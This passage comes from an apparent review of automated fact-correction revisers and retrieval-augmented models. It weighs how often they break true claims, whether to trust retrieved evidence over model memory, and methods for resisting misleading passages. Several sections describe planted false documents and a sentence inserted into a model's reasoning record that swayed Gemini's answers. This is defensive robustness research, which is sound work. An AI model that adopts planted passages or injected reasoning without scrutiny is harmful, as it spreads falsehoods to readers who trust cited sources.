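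A precision of 17.6% means that more than four in five edits did not match the reference. Some of these may be valid alternatives, and many others were probably matters of style, so they should not all be counted as false. But a person would still have to review many edits to find the useful corrections.

The agent was not the best choice for every model. With GLM-4.7, one-pass retrieval had higher precision and recall on factual errors, though the agent made far fewer edits to clean text. With Qwen3-235B, the agent was worse than one-pass retrieval on both measures and still made 0.87 edits per 100 clean characters. Kai and colleagues suggest that some models lose track of their instructions or make formatting mistakes over many steps.

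In one case, an agent avoided a possible over-correction. A paragraph gave three government statistics, including a count of 136 items at the autonomous-region level. Two search results agreed with the text, but a third gave 123. The agent noted the disagreement, searched again, identified the third source as outdated and kept the original figure. RARR, which keeps one snippet per question, could have kept only the outdated one. The paper doesn't report how often an extra search saved a true claim or led to a false edit.

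Cautious wording in the prompt did not solve the problem. The two-stage system's fact-correction prompt tells the model to make the smallest possible changes and warns that retrieved information may contain errors. It also tells the model to use its own knowledge and to leave the text alone if it can't identify an error. These instructions are much better than RARR's prompts, which never allow for a wrong snippet, but DeepSeek's precision with them was still 17.6%. The researchers did not run the same system without the cautious wording, so its effect is unknown.

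In practice, needless edits may matter even more than these tests suggest, because published professional text usually contains fewer errors than the dataset does. Before building the dataset, Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on two million characters of professional text, mostly from government websites. People checked the results and confirmed an average of about four errors per 10,000 characters, not counting punctuation. The dataset has about 49, including punctuation.

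The real density must be higher than four errors per 10,000 characters, since the products miss errors. But if it were four, and the GLM-4.7 agent edited correct text at its measured rate of 0.15 edits per 100 characters (15 per 10,000), the agent would make nearly four needless edits for every error in the text, even if it found all the errors.

### Revising claims assumed to be true

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector, RAC and three other methods on 100 short claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They assumed that every claim was true, so a perfect reviser would have left all 100 unchanged. Each claim came with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it.

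Another model, DeepSeek-3.2, judged whether each revised claim kept its original meaning. The table shows how many of the 100 did for each model used to run the reviser.

| Model | FactCorrector | RAC | CRITIC | Prompt using only the model's knowledge | Prompt using only retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87 | 87 | 41 | 30 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 | 77 | 31 | 17 | 6 |
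| Granite 4.0 small | 78 | 73 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Granite 4.0 tiny | 97 | 84 | 77 | 40 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66 | 89 | 9 | 37 | 19 |

FactCorrector and RAC did much better than the simpler methods, but neither consistently beat the other. Across the five models, RAC kept the meaning of 82 claims on average, and FactCorrector kept the meaning of 78. FactCorrector's network of probabilities, which weighs passages against each other, did not give it a clear advantage in this test. With only one passage on each side, small differences in how strongly a passage seemed to support or contradict the claim could have decided the result.

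A revision can change a claim's meaning and still be true. If a reviser added a true detail to a short claim, the judge could reasonably mark the two versions as not equivalent. The prompt that used only the model's own knowledge involved no retrieved documents that could mislead the model, yet it kept the meaning of at most 40 claims, and elaboration is a likely reason. If the judge was accurate and the original claims were true, the shortfall from 100 is best read as an upper limit on over-correction. FactCorrector could then have made at most 40 claims false with Llama 3.3 and at most three with Granite 4.0 tiny.

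The same test also shows the weakness of scores based on text similarity. ROUGE and BLEU compare the words and phrases that two texts share. With Mixtral, FactCorrector scored 0.89 on ROUGE and 0.87 on BLEU, while RAC scored 0.54 and 0.23. Yet the judge found that both systems had kept the meaning of 87 claims. RAC had evidently reworded many claims without changing their meaning, which lowered its scores.

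The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Like RARR's preservation score, a score based on shared words would be high for the false sentence about MeTV, at about 0.92, which is above FactCorrector's average with Mixtral. The paper also uses BLEURT, a trained model that compares meaning and may catch more of these cases.

### When a reviser grades its own edits

After the edit, FactCorrector scores the new version with the same checker that found the errors, and keeps it only if the share of supported facts has risen. This should catch an edit that garbles the text or adds unsupported material.

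Checking the revision against the same evidence offers little protection when that evidence is misleading. If a false page leads the checker to label a true claim false, a revision that copies the page will probably score higher than the original, so the system will keep the revision. A useful second check would need different evidence or some other reason to doubt the page.

The same problem affects the accuracy figures. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that FactCorrector raised the average share of supported facts from 70% to 93% with Mixtral on VELI5, their dataset of explanatory answers from Reddit and deliberately false answers from a language model. But they measured that share with the checker that FactCorrector is built on, using the same language model and also Google results. An error copied from a page that appears in both searches could count as an improvement.

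Answers to history questions are a harder test because they were already accurate, with more than 89% of their facts supported on average. FactCorrector improved them very slightly or not at all. In the paper's table, RAC made these answers more accurate with Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b and slightly less accurate with the other two models. The paper's text, however, states that every method except FactCorrector made them less accurate.

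The largest loss occurred when gpt-oss-120b revised the history answers from its own knowledge, without any documents, so misleading pages did not cause it. The relative change was −0.49 on a scale from −2 to 2. Some revisions contained many more facts than the originals, which could explain part of a loss like this, because unsupported new facts lower the score even if every original fact survives.

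People also checked FactCorrector's revisions of 30 answers from VELI5. On average, an answer had 2.3 incorrect facts and 4.4 correct ones.

| Incorrect facts | Share | Correct facts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Not fully corrected | 26.4% | Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| Overcorrected | 3.3% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
| Invalid | 2.9% | Invalid | 2.3% |

Multiplying these shares by the average numbers of facts gives about 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 correct facts lost per answer. These figures are approximate because the percentages are averages across answers. The loss is still large for a system that raised the measured share of supported facts so much.

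"Not preserved" covers both facts that disappeared and facts that changed, and the paper doesn't separate them. FactCorrector's editor has instructions to remove claims it cannot verify, so it may have deleted some nearby correct facts too. The paper also uses "overcorrected" to describe what happened to facts that were already wrong, so the 3.3% is not an over-correction rate for true claims.

### What a direct test would need

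These studies do not measure the share of true claims that a current reviser makes false when it works from live search results. CLFEC comes closest, because it has paragraphs verified as error-free, real searches, and edits that are easy to list. Reviewers would only have to sort the edits to those paragraphs into style changes, deletions, vaguer claims and false claims. Repeating the run without documents would help show how many of the false claims came from the evidence.

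The test would also need enough claims. By the break-even rule, a reviser that fixes 72% of errors can break no more than about 0.7% of the true claims in a text that is 99% accurate. If a test finds no broken claims among *n* independent true claims, the 95% upper limit on the real rate is about 3/*n*. Finding none among 100 claims would rule out only rates above roughly 3%. Showing that this reviser meets the 0.7% limit would take about 430 true claims with none broken.

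## Should a reviser trust the evidence over what the model knows?

When a retrieved passage contradicts a claim, a reviser can rewrite the claim, leave it alone, or ask a person to decide. Most revisers rewrite it. Researchers have reasonable arguments for and against that policy, and the two sides train and test models for nearly opposite behavior.

### The case for following the evidence

The argument has three premises:

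1. Documents can be newer than a model's training.
2. A reader can inspect a source but not a model's memory.
3. Models misjudge what they know.

If all three are true, a reviser should follow the evidence when it disagrees with the model.

Documents can be newer than a model's training, but a search may return an old page, and the text under review may be newer than both the page and the model if a person wrote it recently. Someone who favors trusting the documents can reply that the reviser should check dates, and that documents help with much more than recent events. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave Qwen2.5-14B three sets of ordinary questions along with passages that contained the answers. Its average accuracy was 44.7% without the passages and 86.2% with them. On three other sets, the passages supported a wrong answer, and average accuracy fell from 81.8% to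 30.0%, even though the prompt warned that the passages might be misleading.

These figures give a rough idea of when documents are worth using. Let *w* be the share of questions that come with a misleading passage. The gain of 41.5 points on ordinary questions balances the loss of 51.8 points on the others when:

41.5(1 − *w*) = 51.8*w*

This gives *w* = 0.44, so even a model that false documents easily sway would do better with documents than from memory unless nearly half of them were misleading. The estimate combines different sets of questions, and it compares documents only with the model's memory. A reviser also has the text it is revising, which may be more accurate than either.

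The second premise is about accountability. A reader who doubts a cited claim can open the page and see who published it. If a model answers from memory, there is nothing to open, and asking it for a reason only produces more generated text. But few readers check the citations they are given. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. They checked citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, and hovering over a citation to see its web address seems to have counted as a check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which few people inspected the evidence.

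Even one careful reader who traces a mistake to a bad page can report it, and the operator can then remove that page from the collection. Correcting a model's memory is much harder. This is a good argument for showing sources, but the reviser could do that without rewriting anything, by attaching the contradicting page to the unchanged claim.

Models do misjudge what they know. In ClashEval, Llama-3 was very confident in closed-book answers that were mostly wrong. But models may be no better at judging documents. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested each question once with a correct passage and once with a false one, and tried several rules for choosing between the model's own answer and the passage's answer. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 74.3% when the choice depended on its confidence in its own answer, and 62.1% when it depended on its confidence in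 the passage. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o whether its answer or the passage was correct, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 72.6% and 72.4%.

So it isn't clear that models judge their own knowledge better than they judge documents. Someone who favors trusting the evidence could also point out that half of these passages were deliberately made false. If nearly all retrieved pages are accurate, a model that can't recognize an inaccurate one loses little by trusting them all.

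The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. The premises are about evidence in general, but a reviser edits only where the evidence contradicts the text. If the text is mostly accurate, much of the evidence that contradicts it will be bad. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, more than half of the contradictions were false alarms.

### The case against editing on contradiction alone

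The opposing argument is that a reviser should not edit a claim just because retrieved evidence contradicts it. Its premises are that most claims under review may already be true, that retrieval errs in systematic ways, and that a false claim is more persuasive with a citation than without one.

One objection to the first of these is that nobody knows in advance how accurate a text is, and people tend to run revisers on text they distrust. Correcting everything greatly improved the poor biographies that Llama 2 wrote from memory. The best reply is that an operator can check a sample by hand. A sample of a hundred claims is too small to tell whether a text is 98% or 99% accurate, but easily large enough to distinguish it from one that is half wrong.

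Searching again may not fix systematic search errors. Gao and colleagues tried RARR on news summaries, many of them about little-known people. A query asking where John Doe lived could return pages about a different John Doe. The automatic attribution score on these summaries fell slightly after revision, from 18.3% to 16.9%.

A model's memory may not be a good check on errors in retrieved pages, because it comes largely from the same web. When a misconception is widespread, the page and the model can share it, and both will then contradict a true sentence written by an expert. Memory is more useful against an isolated error, such as a wrong release date on one page, because the training text probably gave the right date many times. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that occasionally ignoring retrieved text can make a model more robust to bad retrieval.

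There is good experimental evidence that citations persuade people. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 U.S. adults answers from Google's AI to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. People trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them when reference links were added, and the increase was about the same whether the links were valid or invalid. But Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones, perhaps because they could tell from the web address that a random citation was unrelated.

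The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 people difficult questions and prepared answers from a fictional AI system. People were less likely to follow a wrong answer when it came with clickable sources.

This shows that citations can protect readers, but the result may not apply to bad revisions. A source can expose a wrong answer if the two disagree. A misled reviser has changed the claim to match the source, though, so a reader who checks the source may find that it agrees with the error.

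The case against automatic editing is the stronger of the two, partly because its conclusion is more modest. It requires the reviser to have some reason beyond the contradiction for changing a claim, such as a second independent source, a later date or an authoritative publisher, without requiring the reviser to believe the model.

### Two aims for training

Researchers who favor deference often call their aim faithfulness to context, which means that a model should answer from the supplied passage. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, go so far as to call a model trustworthy if it relies only on the retrieved evidence and disregards what it learned in training. Like Longpre and colleagues, they trained models on passages altered to support a wrong answer, using these rewards:

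| Answers in the model's response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Only the planted answer | Positive |
| Neither answer | Negative |
| The original answer, with or without the planted one | Negative |

Before this training, Llama-2-7b-chat gave the planted answer on 46.0% of the questions it could answer correctly from memory. Afterwards, it did so on 94.9%. For a reviser, this training carries the same risk as Longpre and colleagues'.

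Zhang and colleagues also tested the same model for side effects of the training. Its score fell from 21.7% to 17.1% on grade-school math but rose from 45.3% to 48.3% on a broad test of knowledge. Neither test includes misleading passages, so these results can't show whether the training made the model easier to mislead.

The training in the last row of the table has another drawback. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 without it, the model tended to give both the passage's answer and its own. Their reward penalizes that response, even though it would alert a person to the disagreement.

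Faithfulness to context makes sense if someone has already checked the documents. For less reliable sources, Huang and colleagues propose situated faithfulness, which means that a model should weigh its confidence in its own knowledge against the reliability of the passage, and give the right answer whether or not the passage is correct. They measure it as:

*SF* = (*A*ₜ + *A*ᶠ) / 2

Here *A*ₜ is accuracy with correct passages and *A*ᶠ is accuracy with false ones. Huang and colleagues assume that a false passage can't help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong, so *A*ᶠ can't exceed closed-book accuracy. GPT-4o's closed-book accuracy was 70.8%, so its highest possible score was (100 + 70.8) / 2, or 85.4%. When told to use the passages, it scored 53.9%, lower than the 70.8% it would have scored by ignoring them.

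Some of the false passages were real Reddit posts containing factual mistakes. GPT-4o mini answered 80.7% of the questions about them correctly from memory, but only 12.5% after reading the false post. Each question had four answer options, so random guessing would have scored 25%.

The measure weights correct and false passages equally, which suits a test of resistance but not every collection of documents. If 95% of the passages were correct, a model that copied all of them would be right 95% of the time, far more often than GPT-4o was from memory. The measure also gives no credit for saying the answer is uncertain.

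Jin and colleagues argue that the right policy depends on what the user wants. In their tests, they instruct the model either to answer strictly according to the passage or to give the correct answer even if the passage is wrong. The same response can therefore be right under one instruction and wrong under the other.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a draft gives a company's hotel allowance as $150 a night, but its private travel policy gives $180. General knowledge can't settle this, so the reviser should follow the policy. Situated faithfulness leads to the same result if the model recognizes that it knows nothing about the company. Too little deference can be a problem here. When told to answer strictly from the passage, Qwen3-32B gave the passage's answer on only 63.0% of the questions in one of Jin and colleagues' test sets. But if the search returns last year's policy, a faithful reviser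 will copy the outdated figure, and the model's memory won't help, so the company has to keep old versions out of the search or label them clearly.

The choice is harder for a drug dose. If a draft gives a maximum of 40 mg a day and a retrieved page gives 30 mg, the page may be about older patients or a different form of the drug. A reviser that is faithful to context would change the figure to 30 mg. Under situated faithfulness, the result would depend partly on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong. A dose that is too high or too low could harm a patient, so someone should check both figures against the official label before changing anything.

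A model's confidence can be especially misleading about a recent election, because a model trained before the vote may consistently name the previous officeholder. The reviser should trust a reliable page published after the result over the model's answer, but should not let a page from before the vote override a newer draft. It needs to check whether the page was published after the result and whether it reports early projections or final counts.

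Gao and colleagues present one change to a difficult historical date as a successful correction. A passage stated that "God Save the Queen" became the British national anthem in 1745. The retrieved Britannica page mentioned that the song was described as a national anthem in 1825, and RARR changed the date to 1825. Gao and colleagues explain that the song was first performed in 1745. But a description from 1825 doesn't show that the song became the national anthem that year. A better revision would say what happened in each year.

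Historians may also disagree about a date. Gao and colleagues mention that some applications may need a stricter standard of attribution, under which a claim must have a supporting source and no contradicting one. A disputed date would fail that standard, which is a good reason to have a person check it.

### Flagging the disagreement

A reviser can leave the text unchanged and flag the disagreement for a person to judge. A useful flag would show the claim, the contradicting passage, its publisher and date, and a proposed edit. In the MeTV case, an editor who saw the page would probably realize that the channel was showing reruns.

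Sending flags to an editor is probably better than showing them to readers. Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that showed the AI's confidence in different parts of an answer. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answer, whether the confidence was high or low. Highlighting disputed claims in a published text could similarly reduce trust in true ones.

Flags also take time to review. The earlier example with 1,000 claims produced 170 contradictions. At two minutes each, an editor would need almost six hours. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on the time it takes, the likely benefit of correcting a false claim and the harm of making a true one false.

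Let *q* be the probability that a claim is false, given the contradiction and everything else known about it. Let *r* be the chance that an automatic edit repairs a false claim, *B* the benefit of a repair, and *C* the cost of making a true claim false. If leaving the text alone has a value of 0, the expected value of an automatic edit is:

*qrB* − (1 − *q*)*C*

Editing is better than leaving the text alone when:

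*q* > *C* / (*C* + *rB*)

For a flag, let *a* be the chance that the reviewer repairs a false claim, *m* the chance that the reviewer approves a bad edit to a true claim, and *T* the cost of the review. The expected value is:

*qaB* − (1 − *q*)*mC* − *T*

In the earlier example, *r* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.47, because 80 of the 170 contradicted claims were false. If *B* and *C* are both 1, editing is worthwhile only if *q* is above 1/1.9, or 0.53, so the reviser should leave these claims alone unless it has more information or someone can review them. If *C* is 2, perhaps because a citation makes the new error harder to notice, the threshold rises to 0.69.

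A second source can change the decision. Suppose another page also contradicts the claim, and pages of this kind contradict 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the second page is independent of the first, *q* rises to 0.88, and editing is worthwhile even when *C* is 2. If the second page copied the first, *q* should not rise.

The next table assumes a single contradicting page, with *B* and *C* at 1 and a review cost of 0.05. The careful reviewer repairs 80% of false claims and approves 20% of bad edits. The hasty reviewer checks one edit in ten, catches any error in it, and approves everything else.

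| Choice | Expected value per contradiction |
|---|---|
| Edit automatically | −0.11 |
| Leave unchanged | 0 |
| Flag for the careful reviewer | +0.22 |
| Flag for the hasty reviewer | −0.10 |

The hasty reviewer is hardly better than automatic editing. Raising the stakes by multiplying both *B* and *C* by 100, as might be appropriate for a drug dose, leaves the threshold for automatic editing unchanged but makes the time spent on review trivial by comparison. If both are only 0.1, even the careful reviewer takes more time than the review is worth, and leaving the text alone is best.

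### Whether people catch bad edits

Studies of people using AI to check facts give some reason to worry about hasty review. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 crowdworkers checking claims. People who read a model's explanations worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this problem, but did not work significantly better than giving them a search engine.

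Kim and colleagues likewise found that explanations made people more likely to follow both correct and incorrect answers. People were less likely to follow a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. A flag that only explains why an edit is needed could therefore make a reviewer worse at rejecting bad edits. Including reasons to keep the original wording might help.

Experts don't necessarily check sources carefully either. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. The sample is small, but a reviewer's job includes judging how well a paper supports its claims. Some reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested letting AI check the less important citations while they checked the critical ones themselves. An editor could divide a reviser's flags similarly,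 checking every changed dose and leaving minor details to the system.

These studies asked people about answers, claims or references rather than whether to approve an edit. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that overreliance research has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong options. An editor reviewing a revision can see the old wording beside the new, which might prompt a closer look. But if only the new wording has a citation, the editor may assume it is better supported.

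An experiment could test this by giving editors good edits and bad edits to true claims, with the bad ones citing real pages that are outdated or off-topic. Only half of the editors would see the citations. The results would provide estimates of *a* and *m*, and show whether citations make editors more likely to reject bad edits or to approve them.

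## Methods that weigh the model's answer against the evidence

A reviser that doesn't edit a claim just because a passage contradicts it needs some other reason to accept or reject the passage. Researchers have tried four kinds of automatic method for this. The first grades passages before the model uses them, the second compares a passage's answer with the model's own, the third adjusts the probability of each word as the model writes, and the fourth checks a drafted answer against the evidence.

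Any of these methods can prevent over-correction by making the model less likely to change any answer, so a fair test needs misleading passages to measure how many correct answers a method saves and accurate passages to measure how many good corrections it prevents. Several of the studies below report only one of these measures.

### Grading passages before use

Corrective retrieval, or CRAG, is an early example. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, placed a small grading model between the search and the answer. The grader reads the question together with one passage at a time and scores the passage for relevance. The system then takes one of three actions:

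- "Correct" means that at least one passage scored above an upper threshold. The system cuts the passages into short strips, drops the irrelevant ones and gives the rest to the model.
- "Incorrect" means that every passage scored below a lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web, with a preference for sites such as Wikipedia.
- "Ambiguous" covers everything in between, and the system uses both sources.

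These names overstate what the grader does, because it was trained to recognize relevance rather than truth. Its positive training examples included passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, and its negative examples were similar but irrelevant passages. A page with the wrong premiere date for *Prison Break* is highly relevant, so this training doesn't teach the grader to reject it.

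In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system from free components, kept the original grader and estimated how much each word raised or lowered the grader's scores. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of his Wikipedia article and lowered the score of a passage about mitochondria. The grader seems to work mainly by matching names. It also gave a low score to a correct passage about who directed *Titanic*, perhaps because film titles were rare in its training data. The analysis covers only nine cases, so it is suggestive at best.

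It does make the grader's verdict on the MeTV page hard to predict. The page names the right show, which should raise its score, but the grader may handle titles badly. Neither effect depends on whether the page identifies the original network.

On 1,385 questions about obscure subjects, the rebuilt system answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 51.4% for a system that read only the top passage. The gap is about 42 questions in a single run, and some of it may be because the rebuilt system read more than one passage. On science questions, the grader returned "Ambiguous" 88.3% of the time, and accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

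The grader usually chose "Correct" for the 40 questions about religion, but the system answered only 5% of them correctly. When the grader rejected every passage, the rebuilt system answered from the model's memory and got no questions about authors, composers or directors right. Some of the rejected passages may have contained the right answers, but Yalavarthi doesn't report how many did, so the number of good corrections the grader rejected is unknown.

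### Grading single facts

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, try to judge truth as well as relevance. Their questions require several facts from different documents. One is which Disney character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon had permission to base its mascot on. Two Wikipedia passages lead to Donald Duck, while a planted document names Mickey Mouse.

The method has four steps:

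1. A model breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934".
2. Another model scores each statement for credibility from 0 to 10, using its own knowledge.
3. The system combines this score with the statement's similarity to the question.
4. A model links the best statements into chains until it has enough to answer.

The combined score is:

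reliability = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A false statement with a similarity of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.1 gets 0.42. A true one with a similarity of 0.6 and a credibility of 0.9 gets 0.78, so the system ranks it higher. But a true statement about an event after the scoring model's training could also get 0.9 and 0.1. The credibility score depends on that model's parametric knowledge, so it may lead the system to reject documents in the cases where retrieval would help most.

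The paper's best results come from its "ideal setting," in which the researchers scored every Wikipedia document 10 and every planted document 1, so the scores identified the documents with planted errors. The table shows how often Llama3-8B gave exactly correct answers on three question sets, with one planted document per question.

| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
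| Ordinary retrieval | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Excluding documents that a model scored as not credible | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG with a model's scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG in the ideal setting | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

Only the last row depends on knowing in advance where the planted errors are. With a model's scores, ReliableRAG beats simple exclusion by 1.7 to 6.5 points, a much smaller advantage than in the last row. These figures are for the version that passes the short statements to the model. A version that passes the original documents instead scored 32.3% on HotPotQA with a model's scores, below simple exclusion.

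The scoring model is the main limit on the system's accuracy. It ranked a Wikipedia document above a planted one about 86% of the time, but the figure for single statements was only 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The 67% somewhat understates the model's ability, because planted documents also contain true statements. In a simplified version of the system, replacing GLM-4-Flash with a stronger scoring model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, raised accuracy on HotPotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%.

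The main comparison has no ReliableRAG results for questions without a planted document, so it doesn't show how much the method hurts performance when all the evidence is sound.

### Comparing the passage with an answer from memory

Another approach is to compare the model's answer from memory with the search results. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) begins by measuring how often the two conflict, using 1,000 questions from four datasets and ten passages retrieved for each question with Google Search. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. The model's memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6%.

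This evidence is useful because most conflict studies don't test real searches. On these questions, a system that always followed the search results would have been wrong in nearly half of the conflicts. That share is well above the 25% at which the calibrated probability correction in ClashEval would begin to help GPT-4o. But the questions came from public datasets about subjects that a model has often seen in training. A model's memory would be right far less often about a company's travel policy.

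Astute RAG first asks the model, given only the question, to write a short passage from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information. The system labels this passage as internal and the retrieved ones as external. The model then groups the passages that agree, identifies conflicts between groups and drops irrelevant material. It proposes one answer per group and picks the most reliable, considering the source, how many passages agree and how thorough they are. By default, this takes two model calls.

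Wang and colleagues report that when every retrieved passage was unhelpful, Astute RAG was the only method they tested that did at least as well as the model without retrieval. This makes it a good safeguard against off-topic evidence. Convincing false passages are harder to handle, because a system that counts agreement can choose a widely repeated error over the model's own correct answer.

MADAM-RAG, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), has several model agents debate conflicting passages and then combines their answers. A later comparison by Jin and colleagues, described below, gives some idea of how well it works.

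### Diagnosing the conflict in five steps

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, make the comparison explicit. Suppose the question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the retrieved passage repeats the common belief that it does. The prompt takes the model through five steps:

1. Give the answer that the passage implies, which is "yes".
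2. Give the model's own answer, which should be "no".
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the statement responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The second step is weak because the passage is already in the prompt when the model gives its "own" answer. Models often adopt a wrong answer from a passage, so the second answer may repeat the first. The third step would then find no conflict and miss the error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest asking for the model's answer from memory separately. Astute RAG already does this, and a reviser could too, by asking a closed-book question about each claim before searching.

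The method was tested on 2,250 examples, some questions and some claims to verify. Each example came with an accurate passage and an altered one. The table shows accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Altered passage | Accurate passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| One instruction to override the passage if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5% | Not reported |
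| Five-step diagnosis | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The five steps gained 15.1 points with altered passages, but a single instruction achieved more than two thirds of that. They also cost 17.7 points with accurate passages. If *w* is the share of passages that are misleading, the method breaks even with ordinary retrieval when:

15.1*w* = 17.7(1 − *w*)

This gives *w* = 0.54, so the method would help only if more than half of all passages were misleading. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and present the method as a way to study conflicts rather than as a general defense.

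The accuracy levels are odd. Gemini scored 44.7% without any passage and 63.0% with altered passages, so the altered text must often have left clues to the right answer. The five-step method even did better with altered passages than with accurate ones. The researchers suggest that their scoring may have credited partial or hedged answers. Gemini also wrote the altered passages, which could have affected how it responded to them.

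A harsher test asked the model 500 questions about common misconceptions and gave it the misconception itself as the passage. Ordinary retrieval scored 15.0%, and the five-step method scored 62.0%. The model wasn't tested without a passage for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of its knowledge the method recovered.

The obvious way to reduce the work is to run the five steps only when there seems to be a conflict. Chen and colleagues tried this with a gate that scored each passage for contradiction. On the altered passages, the gate sent 30% of the examples through the five steps and reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with about 67.5% expected from choosing 30% at random. Every passage in that test had been altered, but the gate left most of them to ordinary retrieval.

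The five steps also produce a written record that an editor could read, but the record may not explain the model's answer. When the researchers inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the record, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the accuracy of three Claude models barely changed. The five steps had raised the Claude models' accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points, so these models seem to have benefited from the steps without depending much on what the record contained.

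### Steering the choice of each token

The methods so far work through prompts and whole answers. Intent-guided decoding, which Jin and colleagues developed, changes the probabilities of individual tokens as the model writes. At each position, it calculates three sets of probabilities:

- *p*(user) comes from the ordinary prompt, which contains the question and the retrieved passages.
- *p*(context) comes from a prompt that tells the model to follow a short extract from those passages.
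- *p*(memory) comes from the question alone, averaged over three differently worded prompts.

For each candidate token, the method then calculates:

new score = *p*(user) × (*p*(context) / *p*(memory))^*λ*

It rescales the scores to add up to 1. A positive *λ* favors the passage, a negative one favors memory, and zero leaves the ordinary probabilities unchanged.

In a hypothetical example, a model is asked which network first aired "In the Heat of the Night", and the only candidate answers are "NBC" and "MeTV". The ordinary prompt gives MeTV 70% and NBC 30%. The context prompt gives them 90% and 10%, and the memory prompts give them 10% and 90%. With *λ* at −0.5, the score for MeTV is 0.7 × 9^−0.5, or about 0.23, and the score for NBC is 0.3 × (1/9)^−0.5, or 0.90. After rescaling, NBC has a probability of 79%.

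Three things determine *λ*. The first is how much the context and memory probabilities differ. If they are nearly the same, *λ* stays at zero. Because this measure compares context and memory directly, it would detect a conflict in which both are perfectly stable, which the stability rule for fact-checking verdicts misses.

The second is what the user wants and the confidence in each answer. The method starts with a 30% preference for the passage if the prompt asks for the truth, and 90% if it asks for strict agreement with the passage. The third is reliability. The method intervenes less if the extract supports its answer poorly or if the three memory prompts produce different answers.

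Before these steps, a filter checks for clear cases. It uses the memory answer outright if the memory prompts favor that answer by at least three to one and mostly agree with each other, and the ordinary prompt doesn't favor the passage's answer.

The baseline scores show why the researchers thought a prompt was not enough. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer, Qwen2.5-14B scored 91.5% without documents. With the misleading passages, it scored 42.0%, even though the prompt described the context as potentially misleading and asked for the factually correct answer. Intent-guided decoding raised the score to 77.0%. The paper lists 500 questions in this set, but 91.5% of 500 is not a whole number. All the NQ-Swap scores would fit 200 questions, which would make them less precise.

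The finding may not apply equally to stronger models. A similar instruction raised Gemini's score by 10.5 points in the study by Chen and colleagues, and GPT-5.5 largely resisted a single false sentence when Jeripity Venkata told it to use its own knowledge.

Jin and colleagues also ran MADAM-RAG. The table averages three question sets with accurate passages and three with misleading ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B, accurate | Qwen2.5-14B, misleading | Llama-3-8B, accurate | Llama-3-8B, misleading |
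|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 44.7% | 81.8% | 44.8% | 66.6% |
| Passages with a warning | 86.2% | 30.0% | 83.7% | 35.6% |
| MADAM-RAG | 63.4% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Intent-guided decoding | 81.4% | 73.9% | 79.7% | 58.8% |

For Qwen2.5-14B, accurate passages had added 41.5 points. Intent-guided decoding lost 4.8 of those points (about 12%), while MADAM-RAG lost 22.8 (about 55%). With Llama-3-8B, MADAM-RAG did worse than the simple warning on both kinds of passage.

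The comparison, run by the developers of a competing method, may be unfair to MADAM-RAG. MADAM-RAG is meant to settle disagreements between passages, but in the misleading sets the context supports the wrong answer, which leaves little to debate.

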